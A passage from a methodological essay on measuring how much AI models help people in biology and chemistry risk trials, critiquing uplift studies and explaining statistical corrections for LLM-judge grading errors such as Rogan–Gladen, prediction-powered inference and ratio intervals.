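The people with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only internet access. However, no participant wrote a complete protocol, and even the best protocols had two critical failures. If validity were scored as 0 or 1, every protocol would score 0, so the ratio of the two groups' success rates would be undefined.

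Counting failures can show progress long before anyone succeeds. If each of the 18 failures occurred independently and with equal probability, an average of 6.6 failures per person would give each person a 0.03% chance of avoiding them all. An average of 4.3 would raise that chance to 0.7%, about 27 times as high, but a trial of 12 people would very likely still have no successes. Anthropic's benchmark for notable performance, an average below 1.8, corresponds to a chance above 15%. Real failures are probably not independent, so these figures only illustrate how graded work can improve greatly without a visible change in success.

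Anthropic does not state who graded these protocols, whether the graders knew which group each protocol came from, or how closely they agreed. A grader who overlooked 35% of the critical failures in the Mythos group's protocols, and none in the Opus 4.6 group's, could produce the difference between 6.6 and 4.3 without any real improvement. Grading that uneven seems unlikely when both groups had AI help. Uneven grading is more likely to distort the comparison with the internet-only group, because its members probably wrote in a different style.

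In a second trial, several external experts independently graded plans by ten people who all had access to Mythos Preview. They did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no control arm, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had helped by imagining what each person would have written without it.

External experts also graded the trials in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. One trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the control arm had only three people, so one unusually weak or strong participant could change its average considerably. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers a later version, objects that some of the human evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts and that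 no third party verified the conclusions.

The same system card shows how a rubric can penalise short answers. On an automated test without human participants, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Mythos Preview 0.81. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric gave points for, rather than to a real loss of capability. In an uplift trial, a rubric like this could give the AI arm extra points for spelling out steps that control participants knew but left out.

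### Large gains without a subjective grader

Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on tests where style could hardly affect the marks. Their 57 novices attempted tasks from eight benchmarks, and about 80% of the tasks were multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under one condition.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

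The exception was a long written task that the researchers scored with a rubric. Participants with AI averaged 0.534 and those without averaged 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. All participants received the main scientific paper on the subject, which may have reduced the advantage of having a model. The researchers accidentally omitted an instruction from one part of the task, so they dropped three of that part's ten grading criteria. The omission mainly affects comparisons with models working alone, because both groups of participants had the same incomplete instructions.

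The largest gains appeared on the multiple-choice tests. If lenient grading of AI-assisted prose had caused the uplift, they should have appeared on the rubric-scored task instead. Grader bias may still affect other trials, but this result shows that AI can improve novices' answers without it.

Novices using AI did not get the full benefit of the models' better outputs. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, models working alone scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422. A lift calculated from the models' own outputs would not reflect this loss.

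### When written answers improve but observed outcomes do not

Zhang and colleagues found a large gain in written and digital work, while Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in completed laboratory work. Both studies gave participants mainly models from the first half of 2025, so the model versions can't easily explain the difference. But the participants and tasks differed. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates, while Zhang and colleagues gave their multiple-choice tests to people without a scientific background.

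Part of the explanation is low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the control arm did, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would require roughly 250 people per arm. The trial's main result is therefore weak evidence against a useful effect.

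But the combined estimate suggests that statistical power does not fully explain the difference. Its upper limit is 2.62, while the confidence interval from Zhang and colleagues corresponds to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3, so the two ranges barely overlap. Since the tasks also differed, the most likely explanation is that AI helped novices more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

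Hong and colleagues suggest that such a gap could arise because benchmark questions use experts' terminology, while novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. They add that some practical skills are easier to learn from a video than from text. In one task, participants with models requested materials sooner than the control arm but were no more likely to request the right ones. Anthropic similarly says that even a perfect score in its protocol trial would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out.

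The newer trials don't show whether this gap has narrowed. Anthropic's participants had more training than Hong and colleagues' novices and used later models, but they produced only written work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing in detail how AI changes participants' behaviour instead of running formal hypothesis tests. Such records revealed the problem with requests for materials, which success rates alone would not have shown. But description cannot replace a control arm, because people without AI may run into the same problems.

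Researchers could separate grader bias from a lack of practical skill by having skilled technicians carry out a random sample of the written plans from each arm, without knowing which arm each plan came from. If the plans that graders accepted from the AI arm failed more often than those from the control arm, the grades would probably overstate the benefit of AI. If the plans worked for the technicians but not for the people who wrote them, the writers would lack practical skill. Such a test would need harmless tasks, like those Hong and colleagues used. Anthropic could not test the designs from its Mythos 5 evaluations in practice, so expert grades are the only evidence of whether they would work.

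## Correcting the estimate and checking the grader

A tester can correct the lift for a grader's errors if people have also labelled some of the outputs the grader labelled, called the calibration set. The standard corrections work well when a fair share of a model's rare outputs is valid. In the main example, only 0.2% of the reference model's rare outputs are valid, so which outputs people label matters more than which formula the tester uses.

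### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. Let $\theta$ be the valid share of a model's rare outputs and $p$ the share that the grader accepts. With sensitivity $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the grader accepts

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

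Solving for the valid share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

The denominator is Youden's J. In the main example, $r$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.02. The grader accepts 2.176% of the reference model's rare outputs and 10.8% of the evaluated model's. The formula corrects these to the true shares, 0.2% and 10%. Both models have a total rare mass of 0.5, so the corrected lift ratio is 50, compared with a measured ratio of 5.

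If the grader has the same error rates on both models, J cancels. Let $A$ be the mass of a model's rare outputs that the grader accepts and $M$ its total rare mass. Then

$$\text{corrected lift ratio} = \frac{A_G - f M_G}{A_0 - f M_0}$$

The tester no longer needs to know the sensitivity. But the denominator is now the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 0.01088 and 0.01, so a tiny error in $f$ has a large effect:

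| Estimated false positive rate (true rate 0.020) | Corrected lift ratio (true ratio 50) |
|---|---|
| 0.018 | 24 |
| 0.019 | 32 |
| 0.020 | 50 |
| 0.021 | 114 |
| 0.022 | Negative |

Estimating $f$ to within 0.001 with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 labelled invalid outputs. Even then, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from 32 to 114.

The correction is much more stable when the reference model often succeeds. Suppose the reference model has a rare valid mass of 0.1 and the evaluated model 0.3, again out of 0.5. The grader's raw ratio is 2.8 and the true ratio is 3. Estimates of 0.019 and 0.021 for the false positive rate give corrected ratios of 2.99 and 3.01.

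### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's average error without estimating its sensitivity or false positive rate. The tester runs the grader on a large sample of outputs, has people label a random subset, and adds the subset's average label minus grade to the share of the full sample that the grader accepted.

Suppose the grader accepts 10.8% of 100,000 rare outputs from the evaluated model. People label 1,000 of them and accept 97, while the grader accepts 105 of the same 1,000. The grader's average error is therefore an overestimate of 0.8 percentage points, and subtracting it from 10.8% gives a corrected share of 10.0%. The labels alone would have given 9.7%.

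A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share that people accept in the labelled sample, and the two terms in brackets are the shares that the grader accepts in the large sample and in the labelled one. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. When the graded sample is much larger than the labelled one, the most precise choice is

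$$\lambda = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.82 for the evaluated model in the main example and 0.08 for the reference model, so the reference model's estimate depends almost entirely on human judgments.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used the method to estimate how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding a language model's grades on 60,000 searches to human labels on 30 searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. About 49 labelled searches would have given the same precision without the grader. Using 3,000 graded searches instead of 60,000 made almost no difference.

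Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. They also prove that well-tuned PPI++ is the most precise of all for grades of 0 or 1. Their formulas give the following requirements for the main example, if graded outputs are unlimited and people label a random sample:

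| Method | Labels for a 10% relative error, reference model | Labels for a 10% relative error, evaluated model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 49,900 | 900 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 637,000 | 344 |
| PPI | 494,000 | 279 |
| PPI++ | 46,300 | 249 |

For the evaluated model, all three corrections need fewer labels than a tester who ignores the grader. For the reference model, Rogan–Gladen needs almost 13 times as many labels as that tester, and PPI++ needs only 7% fewer.

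Lee and colleagues also compare their correction with using human labels alone. According to their formula, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction is no more precise than human labels alone, whatever the valid share. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

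Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 10% of each pair's comparisons labelled. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 human labels for each pair would alone have given an interval at most about 0.26 wide, so the judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or nothing.

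### Whether two models can share a calibration set

Labelling one model's outputs and reusing the estimated error rates for the other would halve the work. Findings on whether this is safe seem to conflict, mainly because the studies hold different things constant.

Lee and colleagues let the share of correct answers change between the calibration set and the test, but assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under these conditions, Rogan–Gladen stays accurate and PPI becomes biased. The main example meets this assumption. On the evaluated model's rare outputs, the share the grader accepts is 0.8 percentage points higher than the share that is correct. PPI subtracts those 0.8 points from the reference model's accepted share, which gives 1.38% instead of the true 0.2% and a ratio of 7.3. Rogan–Gladen with the same calibration set gives a ratio of 50.

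Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this by comparing their own method, Causal Judge Evaluation, with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the pairs. When the calibration set had the same share, their method's typical error was 0.009 and Rogan–Gladen's was 0.032. When the calibration share was 30% or 70%, their method was off by 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

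Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Their ranking of the methods therefore applies when each model has its own labels, and does not contradict Lee and colleagues.

Fiedler tested a case where the grader's errors do depend on the model. On the biology questions from MMLU-Pro described earlier, Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, accepted more of Qwen's solutions. Fiedler set aside a third of the 717 questions for calibration and compared several corrections. The last column gives Gemma's lift over Qwen, calculated from the estimated accuracies by counting every correct solution as rare.

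| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.048 | | 0.07 |
| Raw judge | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 | −0.15 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's solutions | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 | −0.58 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 | 0.00 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 | 0.23 |

The shared correction made the result worse. For a model A corrected with error rates from model B, Fiedler's formula for the bias in A's estimated accuracy can be written as

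$$\frac{\theta_A\,(r_A-r_B) + (1-\theta_A)\,(f_A-f_B)}{J_B}$$

The judge's sensitivity was much lower for Gemma than for Qwen, so the correction treated many of Gemma's rejected solutions as wrong. The formula predicts that the correction would understate Gemma's accuracy by about 0.46. The estimate was 0.244, while the true accuracy was 0.766.

PPI++ used the same number of labels, divided between the two models, and was the only method to get the sign right. But its estimate was three times the true difference, and its interval excluded the true value. The judge's J was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen, and Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when J is this low.

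Sharing a calibration set doesn't solve the problem for PPI++. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a shared calibration set can stay unbiased only if it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Lift usually compares two models with very different valid shares, so they can't share a PPI correction. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the grader's false positive rate is almost identical for both models. If the rate is 0.02 for the reference model and 0.10 for the evaluated model, using 0.02 for both gives a ratio of 91 instead of 50, and using 0.10 for both makes the estimated reference mass negative. Each model should therefore have its own labels.

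### Auditing each model

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper compromise, in which one model gets a full calibration and each of the others gets a small audit:

1. Collect trusted scores for a sample of one model's outputs, and fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into trusted scores. The curve can also take account of an answer's length.
2. Apply the curve to the judge's scores for the other models.
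3. For each of these models, label about 50 to 200 outputs and average the trusted score minus the converted score.
4. If this average differs significantly from zero, recalibrate on that model's own outputs or don't report a score for it.

In their main experiment, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Adjusting for length raised the share of model pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%.

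The unhelpful system described earlier failed this audit, with an average difference of −0.31. By default, Landesberg and Narayan report no score for such a system. Where feasible, they prefer to recalibrate on the system's own outputs rather than add the difference to its score, because adding the difference corrects only the average. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own code, with an average difference of −0.065.

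An audit of this size can detect errors of several percentage points, but much smaller errors can affect lift. In the main example, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 labelled rare outputs from the reference model is valid. Finding none is compatible with any valid share up to about 1.5%, more than seven times the true share. A calibration that made the lift seven times too small could therefore pass the audit.

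### Which outputs to label

A tester knows which outputs the grader accepted before anyone has to label them, and can use this to reduce the number of labels needed. In the main example, about 8% of the reference model's accepted rare outputs are valid, but only 1 in 4,900 of the rejected ones is. A random sample consists almost entirely of rejected outputs, which provide little information.

If people label 3,000 accepted and 7,000 rejected outputs, the estimate of the reference model's valid share has a relative error of about 10%. A random sample would need 50,000 labels for the same precision. To combine the two groups, the tester multiplies each group's valid share by that group's share of all rare outputs, then adds the results. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of unequal sampling that weights each label by one over its chance of selection.

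Labelling only the accepted outputs is cheaper still. Let $c$ be the valid share of a model's accepted rare outputs. If the sensitivity is the same for both models, then

$$\text{true lift ratio} = \text{measured lift ratio} \times \frac{c_G}{c_0}$$

In the main example, the corrected estimate is 4.96 × 0.833/0.083, or about 50. About 1,100 labels are enough to estimate $c_0$ to within 10%, and about 20 are enough to estimate $c_G$ with the same precision. Finding 1,100 accepted outputs takes about 100,000 draws from the reference model, but the grader rejects nearly all of them, and only the accepted ones need labels.

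This method also tolerates mistakes by human labelers. If they wrongly accept 1% of the invalid outputs, the ratio falls to 45, whereas the same error rate on a random sample would reduce it to about 9. But the invalid outputs that got past the grader may be unusually convincing, and if labelers wrongly accept 5% of them, the ratio falls to 32.

The method misses valid outputs that the grader rejects, so it assumes the grader is equally sensitive to valid outputs from both models. This is less dangerous than assuming equal false positive rates. Labelling some rejected outputs from both models would reveal a large difference in sensitivity, at least on prompts where valid outputs are common enough to find.

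For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of labels between invalid and valid outputs:

$$\frac{\text{invalid}}{\text{valid}} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-r}}$$

They suggest starting with about ten labelled outputs of each kind to get rough values for $f$ and $r$. For the reference model in the main example, the rule then calls for labelling about 20 invalid outputs for every valid one. A tester who wants only the lift ratio and assumes equal error rates should label only invalid outputs, since the sensitivity cancels.

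People should label rare outputs from the models being compared, because a calibration set of ordinary answers would measure the grader's errors on outputs that don't count toward the lift. The labeled outputs should also not be in the grader's training data, because a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it was trained on.

### Intervals for a ratio

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unsuitable for a ratio with an uncertain denominator. Suppose the evaluated model's mass is 0.05 with a relative standard error of 10%, and the reference model's mass is 0.001 with a relative standard error of 60%. The usual interval for the lift ratio would run from −10 to 110, but the ratio can't be negative.

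When both masses are clearly above zero, the tester can calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale. Relative standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the method that labels only accepted outputs, these errors might be 10% for each value of $c$, 3% for the reference model's accepted mass and 4% for the evaluated model's. The combined error is then 15%, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 50/1.34 to 50 × 1.34, or 37 to 67. Subtracting 1 gives an interval for the lift of 36 to 66.

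Fieller's method also works when the reference mass could be zero. It includes every ratio $R$ that is compatible with the two estimates:

$$\left|\hat a_G - R\,\hat a_0\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{s_G^2 + R^2 s_0^2}$$

Here $\hat a_G$ and $\hat a_0$ are the estimated valid masses, and $s_G$ and $s_0$ are their standard errors. The formula assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. With the 60% error above, the interval starts at 22 and correctly has no upper limit, since the data don't rule out a reference mass close to zero. A logarithmic interval would run from 15 to 165, but the data don't support that upper limit.

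Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. The resampling covers both the calibration set and the test set, and keeps the two models' answers to each question together. Fiedler notes that the same procedure works for percentage changes, and lift is a percentage change. If a resample gives a reference mass of zero or less, the tester should count it as having no upper limit, because discarding such resamples would make the interval too narrow.

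### Checks on the grader

A correction is only as good as its assumptions, and several inexpensive checks can show that one of them has failed.

**Error rates for each model.** Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. The models should not share a calibration set if the interval for the difference excludes zero, but sharing can still bias the comparison when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions in the same study, the interval was −0.253 to 0.016, yet the shared correction put Gemma's accuracy 0.089 below Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero, although their true accuracies were almost the same. For lift, a report should also give each model's false positive rate, because two models can have similar J values and still differ enough in false positive rate to change the ratio severalfold.

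**The reference model against itself.** A tester can divide the reference model's samples into two halves and treat one as the evaluated model. The lift should be close to zero. If it isn't, there is probably a mistake in the sampling or the probabilities, or the samples are too small. In the main example, with 100,000 draws in each half, the measured ratio should fall within about 8% of 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction would make the ratio far noisier, since each corrected mass would have a relative error of 37% even if $f$ were known exactly. This check can't reveal a bad grader, because the same errors affect both halves.

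The tester can mix in outputs known to be invalid, such as answers to other prompts, solutions with an altered number, and blank responses, and count how many the grader accepts. A grader that accepts 1% of answers to the wrong question is unfit for the main example. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model's real mistakes are usually harder to spot. The temperature test has the same limitation.

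If two graders give different corrected lifts, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because graders often make the same mistakes. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the estimated difference was −0.115 with Gemma 4 31B as the grader and −0.127 with Mistral Large, and both estimates had the wrong sign. The shared correction moved both further from the true value.

**Expert review of the outputs that matter most.** Experts should read the accepted outputs that contribute most to either mass, especially under importance weighting, and a random sample of the reference model's accepted outputs. In the main example, about 92 out of 100 outputs in that sample would be invalid, so an afternoon's reading could show that the measured reference mass is far too large (by a factor of about 11).

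An estimated difference between two models can also be right by luck. On Fiedler's questions about law, Mistral Large's grades put Gemma 0.025 ahead of Qwen, almost exactly the true 0.026, because they overrated both models by similar amounts and the errors largely cancelled. They would not cancel in the same way if the two scores were compared as a ratio.

### What a report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use language-model judges. It covers the correction, the calibration design, the intervals and the judge's error rates. A report on lift needs a few further items:

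- the reference model and its decoding settings, the rarity rule, and the prompts that the tester dropped
- the criterion for validity and the treatment of refusals
- the grader, including its version and instructions, and its relation to either model
- both models' rare valid masses, before and after correction, as well as their ratio
- the number of labels for each model, how the tester chose the outputs, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed
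- the sensitivity, false positive rate and J for each model, with intervals
- an interval for the lift and the sources of uncertainty that it includes
- the share of each model's outputs that is invalid, which the lift does not show

Fiedler's last recommendation is to weaken the claim when the checks reveal problems, rather than pick the correction with the most favourable result. Suppose a tester in the main example estimates the false positive rate from 10,000 labelled invalid outputs and gets 0.02. The Rogan–Gladen ratio is 50, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.017 to 0.023, and at the upper end the estimated reference mass is negative. The tester should then report that the ratio is at least about 20 and that the data give no upper limit.
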